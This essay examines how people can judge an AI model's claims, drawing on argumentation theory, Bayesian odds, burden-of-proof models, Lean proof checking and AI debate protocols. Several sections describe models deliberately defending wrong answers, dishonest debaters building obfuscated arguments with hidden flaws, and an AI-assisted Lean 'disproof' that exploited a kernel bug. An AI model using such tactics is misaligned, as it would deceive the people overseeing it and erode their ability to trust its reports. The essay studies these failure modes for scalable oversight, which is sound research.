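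Johnson first replied by separating two phases of an arguer's work. While constructing an argument, the arguer has to anticipate only the objections his audience can reasonably expect him to deal with. When revising it, he has to respond to the objections people have actually raised. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* Johnson added that he meant the requirement to apply only to the paradigm case of argument. He acknowledges in a note that Hans Hansen asked what stops the regress in the paradigm cases, but he leaves that question open.

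His more promising reply compares the two tiers. A critic can also demand support for each premise, and then support for that support, but nobody concludes from this that arguments should have no premises. Whatever allows an arguer to stop supporting his premises at some point should also allow him to stop answering objections.

Aikin develops this idea by tracing the problem to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and applying the solutions that philosophers have proposed for beliefs in general. A chain of reasons may end in something that needs no argument, such as an experience. It may rest on a system of claims that fit together and explain things well. Or perhaps every argument stays unfinished, and people stop because they are tired, bored or hungry, on the understanding that they will resume if anyone has more questions.

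The last of these is a poor way to end an argument with a machine. A language model doesn't get tired, so the person will usually stop first, and her exhaustion is not evidence for the claim. An experience is a better ending for the manager, because once she has seen both clashes on the list, she needs no further argument that they are there.

*Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) argues that there is no worrying regress even if speakers must defend every assertion that someone challenges. This duty arises only when someone actually raises a challenge, and people raise a limited number. A model acting as critic, however, can produce challenges faster than anyone can read the replies.

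Adler (2004), in *Shedding Dialectical Tiers*, denies that arguers have any duty to respond to objections. He thinks such a duty would burden them so heavily that argument would suffer, and that a community can achieve the same good by dividing the work among its members. Aikin quotes him as saying that an arguer who has good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Liang and Xie, in *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?* (2010), complain that Johnson wants arguers to answer even objections they know to be misguided. Such answers may preserve the appearance of rationality but do not improve the argument.

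Aikin's defence of the tier starts from the listener's position. An expert may have strong evidence for a claim, while her listener knows just enough to raise some worries about it. She has known for years why these worries fail, so answering them seems pointless to her. But the listener would be irrational to accept the claim until he sees that they fail, and if she ignores him, she looks dogmatic. Her argument may be good in itself, but it has not given him reasons he can recognise as good.

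Aikin goes too far when he says this holds even for an unjustified objection. By his own definition, a defeater must be true, or the listener must be justified in believing it. A manager who distrusts the program because the model wrote it on Friday the 13th has no defeater, so she should drop the worry whether or not anyone replies to it.

With that correction, Adler and Aikin largely agree. Adler excuses an arguer who has good reason to think an objection fails. But the manager can't tell whether the model has such a reason, so if it doesn't answer, she is left with a doubt she can't resolve. She needs an answer, but it doesn't have to come from the model. It could come from a friend who programs or from a test, which fits Adler's view that the work is shared.

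When an AI system answers objections, the burden that concerns Adler also falls on whoever has to read the answers. Searle once told Johnson's student that if he responded to everyone who objected to his views, he would have time for nothing else. A model can answer hundreds of objections in an afternoon, but the manager would have to read them all.

### Choosing the objections

So the manager needs a way to choose which objections to answer. Johnson first removes duplicates, since one answer will do if ten critics make the same objection. Govier suggested that an arguer should consider at least one rival position, one objection to the conclusion and one objection to the argument for it. Johnson thinks the number is arbitrary and dislikes that the rule doesn't depend on how strong the objections are.

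Johnson's own proposal compares objections to missiles. A defender can ignore a missile that is too weak to do damage or too far away to hit. Similarly, an arguer's obligation to answer an objection is greater the stronger the objection is, the closer it is to his position, and the more salient it is, meaning how prominent it is in the debate. Johnson concedes that he hasn't yet put the metaphor into plain terms. Finocchiaro (2007), in *Commentary on Johnson*, observes that Johnson's paper offers essentially no argument for these principles, but he doesn't fault it for this because he considers most of it preliminary work on concepts.

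Strength is a difficult criterion to apply when choosing which objections to answer. *Responding To Objections* counts an objection as strong if it forces a reworking, but often nobody knows whether it will until someone has tried to answer it, which is too late to help with the choice. Johnson had earlier suggested counting an objection as strong if it makes the argument appear wrong, but the same argument may appear wrong to a programmer and fine to a manager.

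Johnson reports a more useful definition from Govier, who asks whether an objection, *if granted*, would show that the conclusion is false or that the argument for it fails. The manager can apply this test before she knows whether the objection is correct. If the program does miss one of two clashes, she can't rely on it, but untidy code wouldn't stop her from relying on it.

A critic can invent any number of objections that would be fatal if they were true, so an objection's strength is not enough by itself to require an answer. Under Johnson's conditions, a serious objection must also attack a premise that is crucial to the argument, and the critic must support it with reasons. Someone who merely says that the program might delete all the bookings has not yet given the model anything it needs to answer.

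Salience is a reasonable guide in an old controversy, where critics have had years to find the weak points, but a bad one for a program that a model has just written. Johnson says that an arguer has no dialectical obligations when nobody has yet raised any objections or rival positions, yet that is when the manager most needs somebody to look for objections. Johnson had earlier considered an arguer who privately knows of a serious objection that nobody has made public, and thought the arguer was obliged to answer it. On that view, a model that has noticed that its program fails after midnight should say so, even if no critic has thought of late parties.

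Finocchiaro describes arguers who do more than this. In the winter of 1615–16, Galileo defended the Copernican theory before gatherings in Rome. According to a witness, he first strengthened his opponents' reasons by adding new ones and then demolished them. Finocchiaro calls this a virtue, not an obligation. A model that did this would help a user who can't think of good objections, although she would have to trust it not to pick only those it could defeat.

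### Attack and defence as a graph

When answers draw further objections, it becomes hard to keep track of what is still standing. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a precise way to work it out. An *argumentation framework* is a pair:

AF = (AR, attacks)

AR is a set of arguments, and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs of them, in which the pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. One can draw the framework as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Dung deliberately ignores what the arguments contain. The rest of the theory needs only a few definitions:

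- A set of arguments S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S *defends* an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. (Dung's own phrase is that A is acceptable with respect to S.)
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if one enlarged it.

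A more cautious standard is the *grounded extension*. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set, ∅, and applying F repeatedly until nothing changes. It contains the arguments that nothing attacks, the arguments those defend, and so on.

Take three arguments from the village hall. P is the model's argument that its program lists every clash. Q is the objection that it misses the clash between the 9:00 and 12:00 bookings. R is the reply that it can't miss any, because sorting puts clashing bookings next to each other. Q attacks P, and R attacks Q. Nothing attacks R, so even the empty set defends it, and R in turn defends P:

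F(∅) = {R}

F({R}) = {P, R}

F({P, R}) = {P, R}

The grounded extension is {P, R}, so the claim stands and the objection falls.

A retrospective article on Dung's paper, written 25 years after it, gives an example with four arguments, in which people disagree about how to treat a patient:

- A: give the first drug, because the guidelines prescribe it.
- B: give the second drug, because a recent trial found it more effective.
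- C: some experts say that the trial had too little evidence behind it.
- D: other experts consider the evidence sufficient.

A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C also attacks B. Since every argument has an attacker, the empty set defends nothing, and the grounded extension is empty. But there are three preferred extensions, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. The last is admissible because B attacks A and D attacks C, which defends B against both of its attackers. The set {B, C} fails because C attacks B. A cautious doctor who relied on the grounded extension would accept none of the arguments. A doctor willing to rely on any one preferred extension could defend either drug. The first drug appears in two of the three sets, but that count doesn't make it the better choice.

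The village hall example shows what this method can't do. R is false, but it counts for as much in the graph as a true reply would. Now suppose somebody adds a fourth argument, S, which says that the 10:00 booking sits between the other two after sorting. S attacks R, and the calculation comes out differently:

F(∅) = {S}

F({S}) = {Q, S}

F({Q, S}) = {Q, S}

The objection now stands and the claim falls. The same program did both calculations correctly. If each new argument attacks the one before, the original claim survives when the number of arguments is odd. Dung set out to formalise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". A model that can always produce another reply will always have the last word unless somebody checks whether its attacks are any good.

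If the chain never ends, as in Govier's regress, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are then two preferred extensions, and nothing in the graph favours one over the other. One contains the claim and all the replies defending it, and the other contains the objection and all the critic's replies.

The method also doesn't account for objections that nobody has raised. An argument without attackers automatically belongs to the grounded extension, so a claim is accepted whether an expert critic searched for faults and found none or a careless one never looked. If no one mentions the party that runs past midnight, the manager can draw the graph correctly and still accept a program that will fail. Dung's frameworks also have no equivalent of legal standards of proof, which require more evidence when more is at stake.

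## How much surviving objections should raise confidence

A graph of attacks and replies can show that a claim is still standing, but not how confident anyone should be in it. Probability theory offers a way to work that out. What matters is how much more often true claims survive such objections than false ones do. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it like this:

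P(true | survives) / P(false | survives) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(survives | true) / P(survives | false)]

The left-hand side is the odds that the claim is true after it has survived the objections. The first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures the strength of the evidence.

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of the programs a model writes for jobs like the village hall's are correct, which gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. If correct programs survive a critic's objection 95% of the time and faulty ones 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. Survival then raises the odds to about 5.5 and the probability that the program is correct from 0.70 to about 0.85. If the model is instead so good at defending faulty programs that they survive 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The probability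 then rises only to about 0.71, although the manager may hear the same answer in both cases.

She also learns less from a failure in the second case. If the claim does not survive, its probability drops to about 0.16 with the first set of rates, but only to about 0.54 with the second.

These rates depend on the critic and the judge as well as the system. Faulty programs will often survive if the model is glib, if the critic's objections are weak, or if the manager believes whoever spoke last.

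Zhang and colleagues measured acceptance rates in simulations where one language model defended an answer and another could accept it, reject it or challenge its weakest part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to the smaller Haiku 4.5, Haiku accepted 101 of 151 correct answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones unchanged. The likelihood ratio was about 4.5 for this pair and about 12 for a pair of OpenAI models.

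On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.8. Survival was therefore, if anything, a slight sign that the answer was wrong, though the difference may be due to chance. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a ratio of about 2 on the same questions. These are only rough measures of surviving objections, because the judging model could accept an answer without challenging it. But they do show that a ratio measured on one kind of question may not hold for another, even with the same two models.

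Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend deliberately wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6% of these, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defence. Both figures are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. One likely reason is that the honest mistakes fell on questions that Haiku also found hard, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set of questions. Planting wrong answers to estimate how often errors survive objections could therefore give too low a figure.

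### How sure is sure enough

The manager does not need to be certain before she uses the program. Let B be what she gains by relying on a true claim and L what she loses by relying on a false one, both compared with not relying on it. If p is the probability that the claim is true, relying on it pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (L + B)

This gives her a threshold of 3/4 if the program saves her an hour of checking and a fault would mean three hours of phone calls. One survived objection at the better rates is then enough. If a fault would mean 19 hours of calls, the threshold is 0.95. Raising her confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 requires multiplying the odds by about 8.1, from 2.33 to 19. She needs three independent survived objections at the better rates, since two multiply the odds by only 5.6 and three by 13.4. If the model can defend anything, she needs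 39 survived objections.

Reading 39 replies will take her more than the hour the program was going to save her. A sharper critic, or a way of checking the answers, would help her much more than a longer exchange.

### Critics who miss the same things

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the objections are independent. Independence means that faulty programs that survive one objection are no more likely than other faulty programs to survive the next, and that the same holds for correct programs. A critic who repeats an objection in new words breaks this condition. Critics who resemble each other also break it, because they are likely to miss the same faults.

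The effect can be large. Suppose a fifth of faulty programs have a fault that a certain kind of critic can never find, so they survive every objection. The other four-fifths survive each objection 25% of the time. A faulty program survives a single objection 40% of the time, just as before (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), and the first survived objection still raises the probability to 0.85. But three survived objections raise it only to 0.90, where three independent ones would have raised it to 0.97.

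Surviving a fourth critic makes a program very slightly less likely to be correct. By then, almost all the remaining faulty programs have faults that these critics can't find. Those programs are certain to survive again, while a correct program has a 5% chance of failing. The manager will never reach 0.95 by consulting more critics of this kind. She needs something that could expose the remaining faults, either a different kind of critic or a test on last year's bookings.

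Copies of one model are obviously similar critics, but the judge can cause the same problem. If the manager wrongly believes that clashing bookings always end up side by side, she will accept every bad answer that depends on that belief.

### Standards and burdens of proof

Courts use a few fixed standards for how much proof is enough. In most civil cases, a party must prove its case by a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. This is the threshold in the formula above when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Criminal courts require proof *beyond reasonable doubt*. They generally refuse to put a number on it, but William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests 10/11, or about 0.91. American law also has a standard between these two, *clear and convincing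 evidence*.

A standard is of little use unless people know who loses when nobody meets it. The party who loses has the *burden of persuasion*. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) adds this idea to formal models of attack and defence, and shows that it can settle otherwise undecided conflicts. If the model has the burden, and the manager can't tell whether the model or the critic is right when they contradict each other, she should not rely on the program.

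*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) mentions that civil procedure may give the burden of proof to whoever has better access to the evidence. This is a reason to place the burden on the AI model, which can run its program thousands of times, while the manager can't read it.

Carneades, named after a Greek sceptic, gives each standard of proof a formal definition. Arguments in it are for or against a statement, and an argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold. There are three standards, from weakest to strongest:

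- *Scintilla of evidence*: at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- *Best argument*: some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
- *Dialectical validity*: at least one defensible argument supports the statement, and no argument against it is defensible.

Suppose the model argues that its program handled forty sets of bookings correctly, and the critic argues that the program compares only neighbouring bookings. If the premises of both arguments hold, the claim that the program is correct meets the scintilla standard but not dialectical validity. The claim that it is faulty also meets the scintilla standard. Whether either claim meets the best-argument standard depends on which argument is stronger. Carneades defines the structure of a dispute exactly but takes that ranking as given, so someone still has to judge how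 strong the evidence is. Gordon and colleagues say they do not claim to have modelled the legal standards adequately.

Carneades is more helpful for deciding who has the burden of proof, because it sorts an argument's premises into three types. An arguer must support an *ordinary premise* from the start. An *assumption* stands until somebody questions it, and then the arguer must support it. An *exception* defeats the argument only if the critic produces evidence for it.

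Suppose the model argues that the program works because a log shows that it passed a test. The model has to produce the log, and if the manager asks whether the log is for the program's current version, the model should show that it is. But a critic who suggests that someone forged the log needs some evidence. So an arguer sometimes has to answer a bare question, even though the question gives no reason against the claim.

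The standard can also differ between statements and change during a dispute. For example, Gordon and colleagues suggest a weak standard for brainstorming.

AI systems could face either a single threshold or one that varies with the stakes. A single threshold is easier to state and enforce. It is also harder to cheat, because someone who badly wants to use a program can't lower it by persuading herself that a mistake would do little harm. And developers often don't know what people will use a claim for, which makes it hard to match a threshold to the stakes.

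But any single threshold will be wrong for most purposes. A threshold of 0.95 would stop the manager from arranging yoga classes with a program that is 90% likely to be correct, but would let a hospital schedule operations with one that has nearly a 5% chance of being faulty. The courts' compromise of having several standards, with the type of case determining which one applies before anyone hears the evidence, seems better. Developers could likewise publish how often their systems' true and false claims survive objections, and let users set their own thresholds.

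### Accepting only on passed checks

The manager's main difficulty is that she doesn't know the numbers. The prior of 0.70 may be a guess, and perhaps nobody has measured how often false claims survive. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure that needs neither a prior nor an honest model. It comes from the theory of *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. In their procedure, a language model is the prover and a person is the verifier.

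Their main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the exchange begins, the organiser lists everything that must hold, such as that two overlapping sessions never share a speaker. Call the number of requirements J. In each round she draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict, she has at least a 1/J chance of drawing it, whatever the model says. The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most q = 1 − 1/J. She may also make mistakes. If she carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

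q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser measures the evidence for the claim with a number, M, which starts at 1. She multiplies M by 1/q̄ after each passed check. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the greatest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 0.05, M has to reach 20.

This works for the same reason that gamblers can't expect to beat a casino. If the claim is false, each round has at most a q̄ chance of multiplying M by 1/q̄, and otherwise M falls to zero, so M does not grow on average. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20. This limit holds however the model adapts its answers and whenever the organiser decides to stop.

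The procedure has several conditions:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays the same throughout. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins.
- Each check has a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the model has said so far.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the model presents its evidence in a confusing way.
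- A true claim always passes a check if the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistake.
- The person fixes the threshold and a maximum number of rounds in advance, and that number leaves room for enough checks to reach the threshold.

The guarantee against false claims holds whether or not the model is honest, but getting true claims accepted requires its cooperation. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed. Each additional check could wrongly reject a true claim, so a review can be too long as well as too short.

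Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person could multiply the matrices again, which is exact but tiring, or multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers, which is much quicker and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With the error rates they assume, multiplying everything again leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer, because the person may make a mistake. Five quick checks take the same total effort and reduce that chance to 3.3%.

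Random checks are less efficient for the schedule. If there are 100 requirements, δ is 0.05 and the organiser is right 90% of the time, she would need more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and she would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work only when each one is likely to reveal an error if there is one.

Another limit is that δ is not the chance that an accepted claim is false. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and only 100 are true. With a δ of 0.05, the procedure could accept 45 of the 900 false claims. If it also accepted all 100 true ones, nearly a third of the accepted claims would be false. How confident we should be in an accepted claim therefore also depends on its prior probability.

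Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks as reliably as the theory needs. Zhang and colleagues also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, and the village hall's model made such a claim. The manager could use the procedure to review next month's list of clashes, but not to establish that the program will always work.

### When a computer checks every step

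A claim about infinitely many cases can have a proof that a computer can check. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the *kernel* verifies each step of a proof, so nobody has to sample the steps or question whoever wrote them.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and it has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for a person to check by reading. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Claude did not have to answer any objections, so how persuasively it could have answered them made no difference.

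The certificate rests on four findings: the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accept the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. They checked the proof in an inert form so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) had already recorded on the day of the release that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

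Using several proof checkers matters because a checker's kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the Lean developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Like a second critic, a second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault. Lean (2026) recommends independent kernels because a disagreement between them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But according to Lean's description of the checker lean4lean, it derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. The Riemann proof also passed two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

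*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a public bet that, within a year of the post, experts will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw in some AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result. The flaw could be a bug in Lean, or the proof could be valid but the theorem not quite the one people wanted.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily Lean code can state something other than the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is greater than 2. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers". That statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Code can also prove something true but less interesting. OpenAI released 290 mathematical papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about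 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean is a single line, but it needed correcting too. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude that point and that two other mathematicians objected. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

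Experts could settle that objection because they had only one line and some well-tested definitions to consider. Settling such an objection is harder when the statement is long. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

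The manager could face the same problem on a small scale. A model might prove in Lean that its program lists every clash, and every checker might accept the proof. But if the formal statement defines a booking by its start and end times on a single day, the program can still fail when a party runs past midnight.

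## What debate protocols can guarantee in theory

Most claims have no proof that a computer can check, because their truth depends partly on human judgement. No program can verify that a contract is fair or that a medical study has no serious flaws. The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 hoped that a person could settle such questions by judging only a few simple points. Several theorems now describe when a debate must reach the correct answer. They treat debate as a game with exact rules, which makes it easier to see what that hope depends on.

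### The 2018 game

The game Irving and colleagues proposed is zero-sum, and the two debaters may give the same answer. They argue in turn, and the judge then decides which of them has said the most useful true things. Papers on debate usually call the debaters Alice and Bob.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because she may have felt sure about Bali before Alice mentioned the passport.

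The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing all the beaches and average temperatures, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had responded to "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best choice. One line can be enough because a strong opponent attacks the weakest point in the case. If that point holds, the judge also has some reason to trust the points the opponent passed over. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in a game of Go can still watch two professionals play and get a good idea of which is stronger.

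All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting. They worry, among other things, that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

### What perfect debaters could establish

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, to see which questions the game could settle in principle. H runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as practical, and those whose running time doubles with each extra symbol as impractical.

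On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. It can do more if Alice may offer evidence, since a solution is often easier to check than to find. Adding Bob extends its reach again. If Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one reply, y, then Alice can win on question q exactly when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

This can be written as "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Many of these questions would take longer than the age of the universe to answer by any known method.

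Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, which is one too many. She must also say how many are below 500. If she truthfully says 95, she has committed herself to 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide it again. After ten rounds, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers of up to a thousand binary digits, a thousand rounds would be enough, though nobody could check all those numbers one by one.

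But Bob has to know which half contains the lie. In the proof he always does, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE. Experiments are needed to find out how well people judge and whether training teaches models to play well.

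### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported tests of debate on physics problems, with human debaters and judges. The tests revealed difficulties, some of which had remedies. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit what came later. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate played the copy.

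They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A debater can build one for a false answer as follows:

1. Choose a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is false. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if one assumes it.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
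3. Defend each of those two steps in the same way, with new subclaims, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that is as likely to be true as not. Alice asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second is true by the rules of logic. Neither debater knows which one is false. Alice can split both claims in the same way, which leaves four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which only one is false.

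Bob may know that F is false, because he worked it out another way. But when the judge asks where Alice's argument goes wrong, he can only reply that it must go wrong somewhere. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. If Bob could always tell which half of such an argument was false, he could use that ability to find the factors, and factoring such numbers is hard enough that much of the internet's security has relied on it.

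Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is far harder than testing whether a number is prime, so nobody having found a factor is weak evidence that there isn't one. Their physics examples were more troubling because, as far as they could tell, they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

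The judge can't simply reject long arguments that fail if any one step is wrong, since honest arguments may also take this form. A dishonest Bob can then say of an honest argument what an honest Bob says of an obfuscated one, that it contains a mistake he can't find. The judge is unlikely to tell the two cases apart by checking a step, because a step of the honest argument will be correct and a step of the obfuscated argument almost certainly will be too.

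This is why she can't conclude that an argument has no flaw just because nobody has shown her one. A capable critic's failure to find a flaw is normally better evidence than a passed random check, because the critic looks where flaws are most likely, but here Bob does no better than chance. If he picks one of the 1,024 claims, the obfuscated argument survives with probability 1,023/1,024 and an honest one with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.001. Even after a hundred different claims have passed, it is only about 1.11.

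Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could confirm any claim supported by an argument whose steps people could understand, even if the whole argument was impossibly long. They concluded that judges could trust only arguments short enough to search and arguments robust enough that the conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. Later protocols build on these two kinds of argument.

### Writing out every step

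In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument. The other debater, Bob, reads it and points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because Bob can check the entire text with about as much work as Alice needed to write it. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

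This would make it possible to train a model to draft long contracts, for example, even when no expert has time to read each one. A human rater would see only the few sentences in dispute.

People often disagree about such sentences, so the protocol also has a version for judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She excludes one because of a clear flaw in its method and estimates that 3/4 of people would agree about the flaw. Bob disputes her estimate. The judge then asks a group of raters about the flaw, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

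Tiny errors in Alice's estimates could add up over a long argument and change its conclusion, even if none is large enough for Bob to challenge. The theorem therefore also assumes that the argument is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probabilities of the individual human judgements shift by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × ε. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, which can be increased by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

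A fixed number of judgements can still be large. If K is 1, the paper's constants imply that the judge would collect roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with different constants. The result is important because it describes how the number of judgements grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many to collect.

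The larger limitation is that it covers only arguments that people could check in full, given enough time. For a program as short as the village hall's, Alice could reasonably explain every line. For a large system, she would have to document each part thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Some knowledge doesn't come with such an argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down reasons that a layperson could verify, as with the caretaker who recognises people by their footsteps.

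### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let Alice, the prover, leave most of her argument unwritten. She splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

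The scoring compares Bob's estimate for each claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, and the last estimate with the judge's decision. Alice gains points in proportion to the size of a discrepancy if she named its direction correctly, and loses that many if she named the wrong direction.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice picks one, says his estimate is too low, and the judge decides it. If the subclaim is true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gains

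0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice does no better by calling the estimate too high. In the 2018 game, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and Alice's lie would have succeeded nine times out of ten.

In general, Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth. The theorem shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can achieve this on average without vastly more computing power than she has. But the bound on Bob's work grows so fast with the number of subclaims per level that going from one to ten multiplies it by more than a billion, so each split must produce only a few parts. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find such a Bob, because every step of the construction requires the correct answers.

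An honest Alice faces a different problem. Suppose she has a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false but each step is 99% likely to be right, because he claims that exactly one step is wrong and he can't tell which. His estimates are consistent, and Alice gains only 0.01 by challenging any one step. An honest Bob would respond to an obfuscated proof in the same way.

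The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. For the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when 2/3 of them do, ρ is only 4. If Bob flatly denies this claim, his estimate for at least one study must be wrong by 0.25 or more, and Alice can exploit an error of that size. If she has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims correctly, she is guaranteed a minimum average score whatever Bob does. If her only arguments are unstable, she may lose even though she is right.

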